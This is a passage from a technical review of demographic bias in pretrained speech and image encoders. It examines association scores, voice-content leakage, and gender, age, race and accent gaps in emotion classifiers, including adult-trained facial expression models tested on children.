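$$s(w) = \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} \cdot v, \qquad v = \mathrm{mean}_{a \in A}\frac{a}{\lVert a \rVert} - \mathrm{mean}_{b \in B}\frac{b}{\lVert b \rVert}$$

where $v$ points from the average unpleasant clip to the average pleasant one. This is a linear head. Its weights are a difference between two averages, and it reads embeddings that have all been scaled to the same length. The association test therefore measures the gap between groups in the output of one very simple valence classifier.

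The trained heads were also linear. Each took a weighted average of the encoder's layers, reduced it to 256 numbers, averaged over time and produced a single number. Their training data included all 120 clips that define $v$. So the study compared two linear valence classifiers, built partly from the same clips and run on the same test recordings. Fairly high agreement is to be expected, and the 30 disagreements need explaining. A classifier trained on other people's voices could behave quite differently.

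The score also depends on choices that a buyer may not know about. The share of scores that matched the human pattern was 52% with embeddings from the first layer alone, 92% with the middle layer and 73% with the last. The average result for accents reversed when the researchers used the recordings from the original psychology experiment, in which two actors read eight short phrases. The findings also did not carry over to tests with British voices. Small samples make the score noisier, with a standard error of $d$ of about 0.12 for 60 recordings per group but 0.33 for ten, which is larger than the conventional "small" effect of 0.2.

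### A retest on six emotion datasets

In *Emo-bias*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2024) repeated the comparison for gender with 15 speech encoders and six emotion datasets, four acted and two from podcasts. For each classifier, they used F1 to measure how much better it recognised each emotion in women than in men, then subtracted the total for negative emotions from the total for positive ones. A high value means the classifier is relatively good at recognising happiness in women and anger or sadness in men. If the association score predicts bias, classifiers built on encoders that place women's speech closer to pleasant speech should have higher values.

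The table shows the correlation across the encoders. Each row uses a different source for the pleasant and unpleasant recordings, and each column uses a different dataset to train and test the classifiers.

| Source of pleasant and unpleasant speech | BIIC-Podcast | CREMA-D | IEMOCAP | MSP-Improv | NNIME | MSP-Podcast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morgan set | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.31 | -0.56 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
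| NNIME | -0.45 | -0.37 | -0.01 | 0.02 | -0.22 | -0.43 |
| MSP-Improv | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.06 | -0.31 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| MSP-Podcast | -0.30 | -0.16 | -0.09 | 0.04 | -0.03 | -0.32 |

For classifiers trained on MSP-Podcast, the correlation between encoder bias and classifier bias is 0.44 with the Morgan clips and -0.43 with clips from NNIME, a set of Mandarin dialogues between actors. A buyer could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same encoders by switching to a different set of 120 recordings. With 15 encoders, a correlation must exceed about 0.51 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level. The researchers calculated 48 correlations, including a second version of each with different layer weights. Two positive and two negative correlations passed that threshold, and chance alone would produce two or three.

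Lin and colleagues offer two reasons for the conflict with the earlier study. They trained each classifier on at least 4,000 clips instead of 1,800, and they examined the size of the bias instead of only its direction. The two studies also differ in what they counted as bias in a classifier. Shifting every prediction for one group toward pleasantness changes that group's average valence, but the effect on F1 depends on how many clips cross a boundary between emotions. The association score might therefore predict a classifier's average ratings but not its errors.

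How often each emotion appeared in women's and men's training clips was a better predictor of the gender gaps. In the acted datasets, the correlation between the two across emotions ranged from 0.35 to 1.00, though some of these correlations were calculated from only four emotions.

### Image encoders before and after adaptation

Studies of language models had already produced mixed results. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) describes a 2021 comparison of hundreds of models that found no reliable correlation between bias in representations and bias in applications. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) says later studies found a weak link after fine-tuning and a stronger one with prompting. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that bias transferred when measured the same way before and after adaptation.

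The strongest correlations come from models used without any adaptation. Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025), in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, tested three models that match images with text. They gave each photograph of a face an association score by comparing its similarity to sentences containing the 25 most positive and the 25 most negative words in a list of about 20,000. They then had the model retrieve the 500 closest sentences from the whole list and averaged people's valence ratings of the words. Over 114 analyses, covering images and text and six combinations of race and gender, the association score and the retrieved valence had an average rank correlation of 0.83.

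Both quantities are computed from the same similarities between the same photographs and words, so a high correlation is close to guaranteed. Ghate and colleagues reply that the relationship is not trivial, because its strength differs between groups. That is a fair point about the groups, but each correlation is calculated across items from a single group in a single model. The correlations therefore show that photographs with unpleasant associations retrieve unpleasant words, but not which of several encoders treats the groups most unequally.

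#### Associations that persist through fine-tuning

In *Variation of Gender Biases in Visual Recognition Models Before and After Finetuning*, Ranjit, Ray and colleagues (2023) compared gender associations in six pretrained image models before and after fine-tuning them to label objects. They fine-tuned each model once on COCO and once on Open Images, a much larger and noisier collection. An association test measured how much more closely the models linked men with cars or surfboards, and women with fashion items, than the reverse. The table shows the scores before and after fine-tuning on Open Images.

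| Model | Cars, before | Cars, after | Surfboards, before | Surfboards, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.96 | 0.76 | 1.03 | 0.58 |
| BiT (ResNet-50, 21,000 ImageNet classes) | 0.52 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.04 |
| MoCo | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.44 | -0.12 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.19 | 0.33 | 0.14 | -0.13 |
| SimCLR | 0.13 | 0.33 | 0.15 | -0.27 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.09 | -0.25 |

CLIP and BiT had the strongest associations both before and after fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the before and after scores is 0.77 for both objects, which with six models gives a $p$-value of about 0.1. This is some of the better evidence that an encoder's score can predict something about the adapted model, at least when the scores are far apart. But ResNet-18, SimCLR and ResNet-50 started with weak associations between men and cars and acquired stronger ones from the new data, so a low score before fine-tuning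 is little assurance of a low score afterwards.

Ranjit and colleagues also proposed a "bias transfer score". It ranks pairs of image sets, such as cars pictured with a man and cars alone, by the similarity of their embeddings, then correlates the rankings from before and after fine-tuning. Five of the six models scored higher with COCO than with Open Images, which they take as a sign that small datasets preserve more of the original bias. However, the COCO and Open Images scores used different test photographs, and the $p$-values imply only nine pairs for COCO and 12 for Open Images.

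A high transfer score does not always mean that a gender bias survived. BiT scored 0.80 on COCO, but in its embeddings, cars pictured with men were no longer closer to plain cars than cars pictured with women were. Much of the ranking probably reflects what the objects look like, which any good image model should preserve. The study also examined only the embeddings and did not compare the fine-tuned models' errors on women and men.

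#### Scores that change with the photographs

Training with a shared language model made Ramos and colleagues' ten CLIP models nearly alike. The models' original bias did not reliably predict the bias of the finished systems, or even which group it favored. A CLIP model that matched captions more accurately to photographs of lighter-skinned people did not necessarily lead to better answers about them.

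The correlations may also be weak because a model's bias varies with the kind of photograph. In an earlier part of the same study, the researchers measured how evenly 29 CLIP models found the right captions for photographs of different groups, first on a whole collection and then within clusters of similar pictures. The model with the fourth-smallest gender bias overall had the largest on photographs with guitars. For photographs with watermarks, the models' ranking by gender bias resembled the overall ranking, with a correlation of 0.59. For the other four clusters, the correlations with the overall ranking were between -0.12 and 0.29, and none was significant.

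Some of this instability may be noise, since the researchers accepted clusters of as few as 100 photographs. Either way, a buyer cannot assume that a bias score from a public collection applies to the pictures a product will receive. For example, a company that sorts photographs of musicians would need to measure bias on that kind of photograph.

### Leakage between voice and content

In *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity*, Shamsaie and Modarressi (2026) propose a different kind of score, based on how far an encoder mixes up who is speaking with what they say. They wrote 120 emotionally neutral sentences and had Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash speech synthesizer read each one in 24 voices and ten styles, such as cheerful, angry and whispered. The voices cover every combination of two genders, three age bands and four accents (American, Indian, Spanish and Mandarin). The resulting 28,800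 clips total about 45 hours. Real recordings rarely allow groups to be compared this way, because people from different groups usually say different things into different microphones.

To measure mixing, the researchers first rescale the embeddings so that they vary about equally in every direction. They then find the eight directions that best separate the 120 sentences, which span the content subspace, and the eight that best separate the 24 voices, which span the voice subspace. The overlap between two subspaces depends on their principal angles $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_8$. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, and each later angle is the smallest among directions perpendicular to those already used. Leakage is the average squared cosine:

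$$\Lambda = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8}\cos^2\theta_i$$

Leakage is 0 when the subspaces are perpendicular and 1 when they coincide. Two random sets of eight directions among 1,024 would have a leakage of about 0.01. The ten encoders in the study ranged from 0.29 for WavLM to 0.56 for Parakeet, a speech recogniser, so the voice and content subspaces in all of them overlap far more than random ones would.

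#### What the bound assumes

The case of one direction per subspace shows why mixing might cause unfairness. Suppose the content direction and the voice direction are 60 degrees apart, so $\Lambda$ is 0.25. If two groups' average voices differ by 1 along the voice direction, the average outputs of a head that uses only the content direction will differ by $\cos 60° = 0.5$ between the groups, even when both groups say the same sentences.

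With $m$ directions per subspace, the result depends on where the head and the group difference point, so Shamsaie and Modarressi average over the possibilities. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the groups' average embeddings, $\delta$ its length, and $\rho^2$ the share of the head's squared weights that lies in the content subspace. They prove that

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(w \cdot \Delta)^2\right] \ge \rho^2\,\frac{\delta^2}{m}\,\Lambda$$

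where $w$ is a head with weights of total length 1. The two sides are equal when the head lies entirely in the content subspace. For such a head and $m = 8$, the typical difference between groups is $0.19\,\delta$ at WavLM's leakage and $0.26\,\delta$ at Parakeet's.

The proof assumes that the embedding is the sum of separate contributions from content, voice and style, and that the groups differ only in voice. It also assumes that $\Delta$ is equally likely to point in any direction in the voice subspace, and the content part of $w$ in any direction in the content subspace. The last two assumptions matter most to a buyer, because a Mandarin accent shifts embeddings in a particular direction and a developer trains the head for a particular task. The bound applies only to an average over random heads, so that trained head could have no disparity in an encoder with high leakage, or a large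 disparity in one with low leakage.

A second bound covers the worst case, which occurs only when the group difference lies along the single voice direction that overlaps most with content. Both bounds apply only to average outputs, so error rates could still differ between groups.

#### How far the correlation restates the theorem

Across the ten encoders, leakage correlated with the measured average disparity at $r = 0.93$. The researchers give a 95% confidence interval of 0.84 to 0.98, but the usual formula for ten data points gives a wider one, from 0.72 to 0.98. They argue that the correlation is not true by definition, because they calculated leakage from the angles between subspaces and disparity from 4,000 head directions and group differences.

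The two quantities are still dependent, even though they are calculated differently. If the heads lie in the content subspace and the group differences point in random directions within the voice subspace, as in the paper's definition of average disparity, then the average squared disparity equals $\delta^2\Lambda/m$ for any encoder. This is a property of projections, so it holds even where the additive model fails. Sampling thousands of directions then estimates $\Lambda$ a second time. A correlation below 1 could come from sampling error, from differences in $\delta$ between encoders, or from heads that lie partly outside the content subspace. The correlation of 0.93 is good evidence that the researchers calculated correctly, but much weaker evidence that leakage predicts the behaviour of a classifier someone would use.

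The paper's other measurements allow a fairer test. For each accent, the researchers measured how well the embeddings separate the 120 sentences, then took the difference between the accents with the best and worst separation. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this gap grows with leakage, but the correlation between the two, calculated from the published figures for the ten encoders, is 0.94.

Much of the correlation comes from differences between types of encoder. The four encoders built for transcription or language understanding, including Whisper, have leakages of 0.46 to 0.56 and accent gaps of 0.071 to 0.091. The four self-supervised encoders, including WavLM, HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, have leakages of 0.29 to 0.33 and accent gaps of 0.041 to 0.055. Among the self-supervised encoders alone, the correlation drops to 0.23, and their leakages differ by little more than the margin of error.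 Leakage could help a buyer choose between Whisper and WavLM, but not between WavLM and HuBERT.

For emotion, by contrast, the correlation between the same leakage figures and the gender gap in separating the ten expressive styles is negative (-0.43), though not significant with ten encoders. emotion2vec, an encoder designed for emotion, has one of the lowest leakages (0.31) and the largest gender gap (0.052). The published leakage measures the overlap between voice and content, but an emotion classifier depends on the overlap between voice and expression, so leakage need not predict its gender gap. The same formula could measure that second overlap.

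#### One synthesizer for every voice

Every clip came from a single synthesizer, so a gap between accents could reflect how that software imitates an accent. Human checkers confirmed that the voices sounded as intended, but a voice can sound Mandarin-accented and still lack features of real Mandarin-accented speech or contain extra distortion. OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2 answered 93.8% of questions correctly for American voices and 88.1% for Mandarin-accented ones. The researchers argue that this gap rules out circularity from testing Google's models with Google's voices. It does reduce that concern, but if the synthesizer renders some accents less clearly, models from every company would do worse on them.

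Comparisons with real speech are more reassuring. The ten encoders ranked almost the same on 60 hours of real conversation as on the synthetic grid (rank correlation 0.93). Disparities measured on the grid also predicted those in real speech across 40 combinations of encoder and group (correlation 0.86). Probes trained on the synthetic voices identified real speakers' self-reported gender 96.2% of the time. They predicted age to within one band 83% of the time, but there were only three bands, so always answering "middle-aged" would score 100%.

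The researchers also built an adapter that lowers leakage, and the gaps between groups shrank when they used it. Its training included group-balanced data, so the lower leakage, the balanced data, or both could have narrowed the gaps.

### When an encoder score is informative

How easily a probe detects a speaker's group is a poor guide to unfairness. *A Probe Shift Is Not a Fairness Fix* (Bourrel, Issam and Spanakis, 2026) measured both detectability and unfairness in three speech recognisers, using English recordings from Common Voice. The probes sorted speakers into two genders, five accents or five age bands, and were scored by F1.

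| Measure | Whisper | HuBERT | wav2vec 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, probe F1 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Word error gap, men and women | 0.8 points | 2.4 points | 3.5 points |
| Accent, probe F1 | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Word error gap, Indian/South Asian and English accents | 3.2 points | 9.3 points | 16.4 points |
| Age, probe F1 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.35 |
| Word error gap, teens and forties | 6.4 points | 9.9 points | 14.9 points |

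Whisper's embeddings contained the most information about all three attributes, but its gaps between groups were the smallest. Wav2vec 2.0's embeddings contained the least, and its gaps were the largest. Three recognisers with different training and decoders cannot establish a general inverse relationship, but they show that ranking encoders by group information can exactly reverse their ranking by gap size. The researchers also altered men's embeddings inside wav2vec 2.0 so that a probe on the next layer classified 99.9% of them as women's, up from 8.1%. The word error rate for those men rose only from 36.8% to 36.9%.

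Association scores are more likely to predict a classifier's behaviour when the product uses the embeddings almost unchanged. Zero-shot classification with CLIP chooses the label whose embedding is most similar to the image's, so a test with the product's own labels and photographs measures its behaviour directly. The next best case is a linear head on a frozen encoder, provided that the clips in the association test resemble the head's training clips. The score then suggests which group will receive more pleasant ratings on average. It is still a poor predictor of which group will suffer more errors, and the retest on six emotion datasets found no dependable link even with frozen encoders.

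Comparing a linear probe's mistakes across groups is more relevant when the concern is errors, but only for the task the probe tests. In the probes of Herron and colleagues, the groups that fared worst differed between transcription and speaker identification, so neither result could replace a test on emotion. After full fine-tuning, or after training a large connector, an encoder score is at most a reason to look more closely at a particular group. The evidence does not support using it to approve an encoder, because CLIP models with different scores ended up nearly alike and image models with low scores picked up new associations from their fine-tuning data.

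A buyer with labelled clips from each group can often measure classifier bias directly instead of predicting it from the encoder. Once the embeddings exist, it takes little computation to train a linear head on each candidate encoder and compare its errors across groups, using the buyer's own task and callers.

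## Differences between groups in speech emotion classifiers

Most published tests of speech emotion classifiers compare women with men. Overall scores usually differ by a few percentage points, but scores for a single emotion can differ by more than 20 points. Evidence on race comes mainly from one collection of acted clips. There is little evidence on age, and almost nobody has measured errors by accent.

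A gap between groups can come from the encoder, from the labelled clips or from the way researchers calculate the score. Training the same classifier head on the same clips with several encoders shows how much the gap depends on the encoder. This comparison can't reveal a bias that all the encoders share, so researchers also need to compare against a classifier without pretraining, but few studies include both comparisons.

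### Women and men

In 2022, Wagner and colleagues fine-tuned seven versions of wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT on the same podcast speech to predict valence, arousal and dominance (how much in control a speaker sounds). Averaged over the three scales and three test sets, the concordance correlation coefficient (CCC), which measures agreement between predictions and labels, was 0.007 to 0.029 higher for women than for men, depending on the encoder. For CNN14, a convolutional network trained from scratch on the same clips, it was 0.043 higher for men.

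The gap between women and men was smallest for arousal, at under 0.03 in every test. On the podcasts, the pretrained encoders predicted valence better for women, by 0.017 to 0.083, while CNN14 predicted it better for men, by 0.080.

The researchers concluded that the pretrained models were fairer to women and men than CNN14 was. The comparison cannot show that pretraining was the reason, because CNN14 also has a different architecture and uses spectrograms instead of raw audio. CNN14 also predicted valence poorly, with a CCC of 0.25 on the podcasts against 0.64 for the best encoder. A large wav2vec 2.0 that the researchers trained from random weights would have been a better control, but they reported only its accuracy and not its gender gap. They also trained each classifier only once, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 between encoders may be due to chance.

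Some of the valence gap may come from what people said. The fine-tuned models could still predict valence when a speech synthesiser read out the transcripts, so they had learned to use the words. Models with frozen encoders could barely do this. If women and men on podcasts discuss different subjects, a fine-tuned classifier could score them unequally even if it treated their voices alike.

#### Fifteen encoders and a baseline

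The 2024 study of six emotion datasets by Lin and colleagues is better designed to show whether bias comes from pretraining. The researchers trained the same head on each of 15 encoders and also on filterbank features, which record how much energy a sound has in each frequency band and involve no pretraining. Across the six datasets, this produced 96 classifiers. A classifier counted as detecting an emotion if it gave that emotion more than an equal share of the probability, so it could detect several in one clip.

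The table shows the average difference between women's and men's F1 across emotions, in percentage points, ignoring which gender had the higher score.

| Dataset | Range over 15 encoders | No pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| BIIC-Podcast (Mandarin) | 8.4–11.3 | 7.6 |
| MSP-Improv | 4.3–6.8 | 2.6 |
| IEMOCAP | 2.7–4.2 | 3.2 |
| Average of all six datasets | 4.9–6.3 | 2.7 |

The gap depended far more on the dataset than on the encoder. Averaged over the encoders, it was 3.4 points on IEMOCAP and 9.7 on BIIC-Podcast, though the two datasets label different emotions. On each dataset, a gap of similar size appeared without pretraining, so the encoder is probably not the main cause.

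The direction of the gap on BIIC-Podcast supports this, as classifiers there were relatively better at recognising positive emotions in women and negative ones in men. The difference between the positive and negative totals was 36.0 without pretraining, 10.7 with WavLM and 44.2 with the NPC encoder. Classifiers trained on NNIME, the other Mandarin dataset, showed the same tendency, while results on the English datasets were mixed.

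The baseline's smaller gaps elsewhere are harder to interpret. Lin and colleagues attribute them to its low accuracy, since a classifier that misses an emotion in everybody has no gender gap for it. The study therefore does not rule out that pretraining contributes to the gaps on those datasets. It also trained only one classifier per combination, so the results don't show how much a gap would change if the same classifier were retrained.

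#### The gap for each emotion

Overall, the classifiers scored higher on women, usually by less than four points, but some emotions had much larger gaps, in both directions. On BIIC-Podcast, F1 for happiness was about 29 points higher for women, and F1 for neutral speech was about 25 points higher for men. On MSP-Podcast, an English dataset with the same eight emotions, both gaps were only two or three points. The largest gap in women's favour on MSP-Podcast was for anger, typically eight to ten points, and the largest in men's favour was for contempt.

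In five of the six datasets, the classifiers had higher average F1 for happiness in women and for neutral speech in men. An unbiased classifier can produce the same pattern, so it may not reflect a bias in how encoders represent women's voices. Suppose a classifier correctly identifies 70% of happy clips and wrongly labels 10% of the others as happy, for both women and men, and so meets equalized odds exactly. The table shows its results if 40% of women's clips are happy but only 10% of men's are.

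| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Happy, detected | 28 | 7 |
| Happy, missed | 12 | 3 |
| Not happy, wrongly flagged | 6 | 9 |
| F1 | 0.76 | 0.54 |

The 22-point gap comes entirely from how common happiness is in each group. This makes it harder to interpret Lin and colleagues' finding that gender gaps were wider for emotions that were more common in one gender's training clips. The imbalance may make the classifier more likely to label women as happy, or it may only raise women's F1, because the test clips probably have the same imbalance. Neither explanation requires the encoder, and the correlation between label imbalance and gender gap was about as strong without pretraining (0.47 to 0.94 across the six datasets) as with the pretrained encoders.

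### Individual speakers

Differences between individuals can be much larger than those between women and men. Wagner and colleagues' podcast test set had 60 speakers, with between 41 and 912 clips each. They calculated a separate CCC for each of the 19 speakers with more than 200 clips. The models predicted arousal and dominance well for most of these speakers, but every model had low scores for two of them. The best encoder predicted valence about equally well for most of the 19, but poorly for speaker 7, who was one of those two.

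The models mostly did poorly on the same speakers when predicting arousal and dominance. The rank correlation between any two models' speaker scores was at least 0.73 for arousal and 0.83 for dominance. This included CNN14, which was not pretrained, so the cause is more likely to be the speakers' voices or the ratings than anything the encoders learned in pretraining. For valence, the lowest correlation was only 0.33, so changing the encoder can change which speakers get poor results.

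A low CCC does not always mean large errors. For example, a classifier's predictions for two speakers could be equally noisy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around the raters' scores. The CCC would be 0.89 for a speaker whose rated scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, but 0.33 for one whose rated scores have a standard deviation of 0.05. Some "difficult" speakers may therefore be people whose emotions vary little on a podcast.

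Triantafyllopoulos, Batliner and Schuller (2025), in *Charting 15 years of progress in deep learning for speech emotion recognition*, used a measure that economists apply to income. They trained 43 audio models, old and new, and calculated each speaker's score $u$ as the average share of each emotion's clips that the model recognised. The Gini coefficient compares the typical difference between two speakers with the average score:

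$$G = \frac{\mathrm{mean}_{i,j}\,|u_i - u_j|}{2\,\mathrm{mean}_i\,u_i}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 if every speaker has the same score and approaches 1 if one speaker has all the correct predictions. On MSP-Podcast, with four emotions, it averaged 0.329 over the models that beat chance. If the average speaker scored 0.5, two speakers picked at random would differ by 0.33 on average. Some of that difference is noise, because a speaker with only a few sad clips can score 0 or 1 on sadness by luck.

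More accurate models tended to have lower Gini coefficients on MSP-Podcast, with a rank correlation of -0.34. This correlation is modest, although the researchers call it high, and part of it arises because the Gini formula divides by the average score. On FAU-AIBO, a dataset of German children's speech, inequality was lower and had almost no relation to accuracy. Neither result isolates the encoder's effect, because the 43 models differ in architecture and input as well as pretraining, and the researchers fine-tuned nearly all of their weights.

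#### Why the group gap can be smaller

*Personalized Adaptation with Pre-trained Speech Encoders for Continuous Emotion Recognition* (Tran, Yin and Soleymani, 2023) attributes differences in how people express emotion to cultural norms and personality. Averaging over a group cancels many of these differences. Suppose speakers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.15 within each gender, and women average 0.03 higher than men. Two women picked at random would differ by 0.17 on average, more than five times the gender gap. A call-centre tool could have equal average scores for women and men while rarely recognising anger in some callers of either gender.

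The same spread makes group gaps hard to measure. With $n$ speakers in each group and a standard deviation of $\sigma$ between speakers, the standard error of the gap is at least

$$\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$$

With $\sigma = 0.15$ and five speakers per group, the standard error of the gap is 0.095, about three times the 0.03 gap in the example. Detecting a gap of 0.03 with 80% probability would take about 390 speakers per group. Adding more clips from the same speakers reduces the noise in each speaker's score but not the variation between speakers.

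### Sex, age and race in acted speech

Most of the evidence on speech emotion comes from acted datasets with few speakers, which makes differences between groups hard to measure. IEMOCAP has ten actors and RAVDESS has 24. CREMA-D has fewer than 100 actors, who read fixed sentences in six emotional styles. Unusually, it also records their age, race and ethnicity.

Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, fine-tuned HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D and then estimated how much each attribute contributed to the classifiers' errors. For a clip and an emotion $c$, the error is

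$$e_c = -\bigl[\,y_c \log p_c + (1-y_c)\log(1-p_c)\,\bigr]$$

where $y_c$ is 1 if the clip has that emotion and 0 otherwise, and $p_c$ is the probability the classifier gave it. A further model predicts this error from the actor's sex, race, ethnicity and age group, together with 100 numbers from the clip's embedding. Each attribute is either 1 or -1, and its weight in the model is its fairness score. A positive score means larger errors for men, white actors, non-Hispanic actors or actors aged 20 to 35, and a negative one means larger errors for everyone else.

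| Emotion | Sex, HuBERT | Sex, WavLM | Race, HuBERT | Race, WavLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | -0.004 | -0.025 | -0.075 | -0.060 |
| Disgust | -0.027 | -0.023 | -0.004 | 0.005 |
| Fear | 0.055 | 0.071 | -0.037 | -0.037 |
| Happiness | 0.140 | 0.180 | -0.023 | -0.041 |
| Neutral | -0.057 | -0.058 | 0.080 | 0.080 |
| Sadness | -0.068 | -0.073 | 0.039 | 0.045 |

The largest scores were for happiness, where both classifiers made larger errors on men. Errors were larger for women on four of the other five emotions. No score for race, age or ethnicity exceeded 0.08 in either direction.

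Comparing two encoders with the same data and type of head helps identify where the bias comes from. WavLM's scores were further from zero for most emotions, but it was also less accurate (62% against 69%), so its larger gaps may just reflect more mistakes. The two encoders' scores had the same sign in 22 of the 24 combinations of attribute and emotion. This pattern could come from CREMA-D, or both encoders could have the same bias, since WavLM's pretraining builds on HuBERT's. The study cannot separate these explanations because it had no baseline without pretraining.

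A linear probe can predict a speaker's gender almost perfectly from WavLM's embeddings, so the 100 embedding numbers may account for part of any difference between women and men, in which case the score for sex covers only the rest. The paper also describes the error model as linear in one place and as a network with a hidden layer in another, so it is unclear how to interpret a weight of 0.14. A single weight per attribute can't show whether, for example, older Black women have larger errors than the separate effects of age, race and sex would predict.

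The researchers split the clips at random, apparently without keeping each actor's clips in a single set, so most actors probably appear in both the training and test sets. The scores may therefore be a poor measure of performance on new speakers.

Lin and colleagues had also tested HuBERT and WavLM on CREMA-D. Their results agree with those of Ogunnubi and colleagues for happiness but not for sadness, where F1 was about eight points higher for women on average across the nine encoders reported in detail. The two measures can give different results because F1 leaves out clips that a classifier correctly doesn't flag, while the error $e_c$ covers every clip. A classifier that more readily labels women's speech as sad will identify more of their sad clips but also mislabel more of their other clips as sad.

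The two studies may also have used different labels. Lin and colleagues used listeners' votes. Ogunnubi and colleagues describe the emotions as evenly distributed, which suggests they used the emotion each actor was told to portray. Studies that use the same encoder and recordings can therefore reach opposite conclusions about which gender a classifier disadvantages.

#### An audio-language model

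Some developers now skip the separate classification head and ask a general model to name the emotion. Qwen2-Audio passes a recording through an audio encoder, then through a connector to a language model, which writes the answer. *Multiclass Fairness Analysis of Qwen2-Audio in Speech Emotion Recognition* (D'Asaro, Márquez Villacís and colleagues, 2026) tested the model on five datasets without further training, giving it a list of emotions to choose from. Its F1 on CREMA-D was 76.6, about the same as that of a fine-tuned Whisper model.

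The table shows two of their measures, in percentage points, averaged over emotions and pairs of groups. The prediction gap is the difference between groups in how often the model predicted an emotion (demographic parity). The recall gap is the difference in how often it predicted the emotion for clips that had it (equal opportunity).

| Attribute and dataset | Prediction gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|
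| Gender, CREMA-D | 3.1 | 7.8 |
| Gender, IEMOCAP | 9.8 | 9.9 |
| Gender, EmoV-DB | 4.9 | 7.4 |
| Gender, RAVDESS | 2.3 | 12.4 |
| Gender, MELD | 4.9 | 9.9 |
| Age, CREMA-D | 1.9 | 5.0 |
| Ethnicity, CREMA-D | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The paper's main conclusion rests on its third measure, the gap in overall accuracy, which reached 46.6 points between women and men on RAVDESS. This figure is hard to reconcile with the recall gap of 12.4. If both groups have the same mix of emotions, with a share $\pi_c$ of clips for emotion $c$ and recalls $r_c^A$ and $r_c^B$, then

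$$\left|\sum_c \pi_c\,(r_c^A - r_c^B)\right| \le \sum_c \pi_c\,\bigl|r_c^A - r_c^B\bigr|$$

The accuracy gap between two groups is a weighted average of their recall gaps on each emotion. Actors in RAVDESS all performed the same emotions, with half as many neutral clips as clips of each other emotion. The accuracy gap there cannot be more than about 13 points, so the published accuracy gaps are not reliable evidence of unfairness.

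Even the recall gaps may be mostly noise on the smallest datasets. The researchers limited MELD to the six main characters of the television series *Friends*, so its gender gap compares three actresses with three actors. The gaps are also absolute values, so random variation between speakers raises them on average. If the standard deviation between speakers were 15 points and there were no real gender difference, three speakers per group would still produce an average gap of about 10 points, and five about 8. The reported gaps were 9.9 points on both MELD and IEMOCAP.

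Absolute values also do not show which group did worse, and the study's results cannot be used to trace a gap to the encoder. D'Asaro and colleagues reported accuracy for HuBERT, WavLM, Whisper and three other audio-language models, but tested fairness only for Qwen2-Audio. A gap could come from the audio encoder, the connector, the language model or the wording of the prompt.

### Age and accent

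Older people are largely missing from speech emotion data. *How to Explore Biases in Speech Emotion AI with Users?* (Borre, Wold and colleagues, 2025) cites a count of 92 datasets, only five of which included anyone aged 65 or over. The study tested Wagner and colleagues' model on 12 Danish teenagers and 12 Danish adults aged 55 to 82. Each person said "It is time to get ready" in a happy, sad, angry and calm voice, twice in English and twice in Danish. The researchers measured how far the model's predicted valence and arousal were from a target chosen for each emotion.

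The study found no significant difference between the age groups or the languages, but with 12 people per group, a test would usually miss any difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. The distance also depends on acting ability, because the target was the emotion each person was trying to express, not the one a listener heard. The study used a single model, so it couldn't have shown that the encoder caused a gap.

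Evidence on accents is weaker still. None of the five datasets in the Qwen2-Audio study had accent labels. *CO-VADA* (2025) summarizes earlier work on bias, but it cites work on emotion recognition only for gender bias and work on speech recognition for accent bias. The association study by Slaughter and colleagues compared predicted valence for US and Korean accents, but not errors.

Classifiers may predict valence less accurately for non-native speakers. Fine-tuned classifiers rely partly on words to predict valence, and frozen speech encoders hold less of the information needed to transcribe non-native speakers. A classifier that misrecognizes the words "I'm not unhappy" could get the valence wrong even if it handles tone of voice well. No study has tested this link directly.

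Comparing how well speech emotion classifiers work across accents would take more than recordings of people with different accents. Shamsaie and Modarressi point out that differences in wording and equipment can be mistaken for differences between voices. The emotion labels are also uncertain. In *Cross-Lingual Speech Emotion Recognition* (2024), German listeners recognised emotion well in Mandarin speech but much less well in the Tianjin dialect, and Chinese listeners also found the dialect harder. If raters don't know an accent well, a classifier can match their labels and still misjudge the speaker's emotion.

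## Differences between groups in facial emotion and other image classifiers

When a classifier makes more mistakes about one group, the cause may be the encoder or the head. In a feature deficit, the embeddings hold too little of the information the task needs for that group, like the unequal feature quality found in speech encoders. With a misfitted head, the embeddings hold the information, but the head has a decision boundary that suits another group. The distinction matters because a developer can train a new head in minutes but usually cannot pretrain a new encoder.

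To tell the two apart, a developer can freeze the encoder, train a new head on people from the affected group, and test it on other people from that group. Let $R_g(h)$ be the error rate of head $h$ on group $g$, let $h_0$ be the original head, and let $h_c$ be the new one, trained on children. The gap between children ($c$) and adults ($a$) then splits into two parts:

$$R_c(h_0) - R_a(h_0) = \underbrace{R_c(h_0) - R_c(h_c)}_{\text{misfit}} + \underbrace{R_c(h_c) - R_a(h_0)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

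If the original head misclassifies 40% of children and 15% of adults, and the new head misclassifies 18% of children, then misfit accounts for 22 points of the 25-point gap between children and adults. The other three points may come from a feature deficit, or from children's expressions being harder to label.

### Adult-trained models on children's faces

Hallmen, Kampa and André (2026), in *Whose Face Is It Anyway?*, ran this kind of test on five expression classifiers that other groups had trained on AffectNet, a large collection of mostly adult faces from the web. The main test set was CAFE, which has 1,192 photographs of children aged two to eight making seven expressions. The researchers froze each model's features, trained a new linear head on photographs of 108 children, and tested it on photographs of 46 others. The table compares the new head's accuracy with that of the original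 head, which had seen no examples from CAFE (zero-shot use).

| Model | Original head | New linear head |
|---|---|---|
| EmotiEffLib | 64% | 91% |
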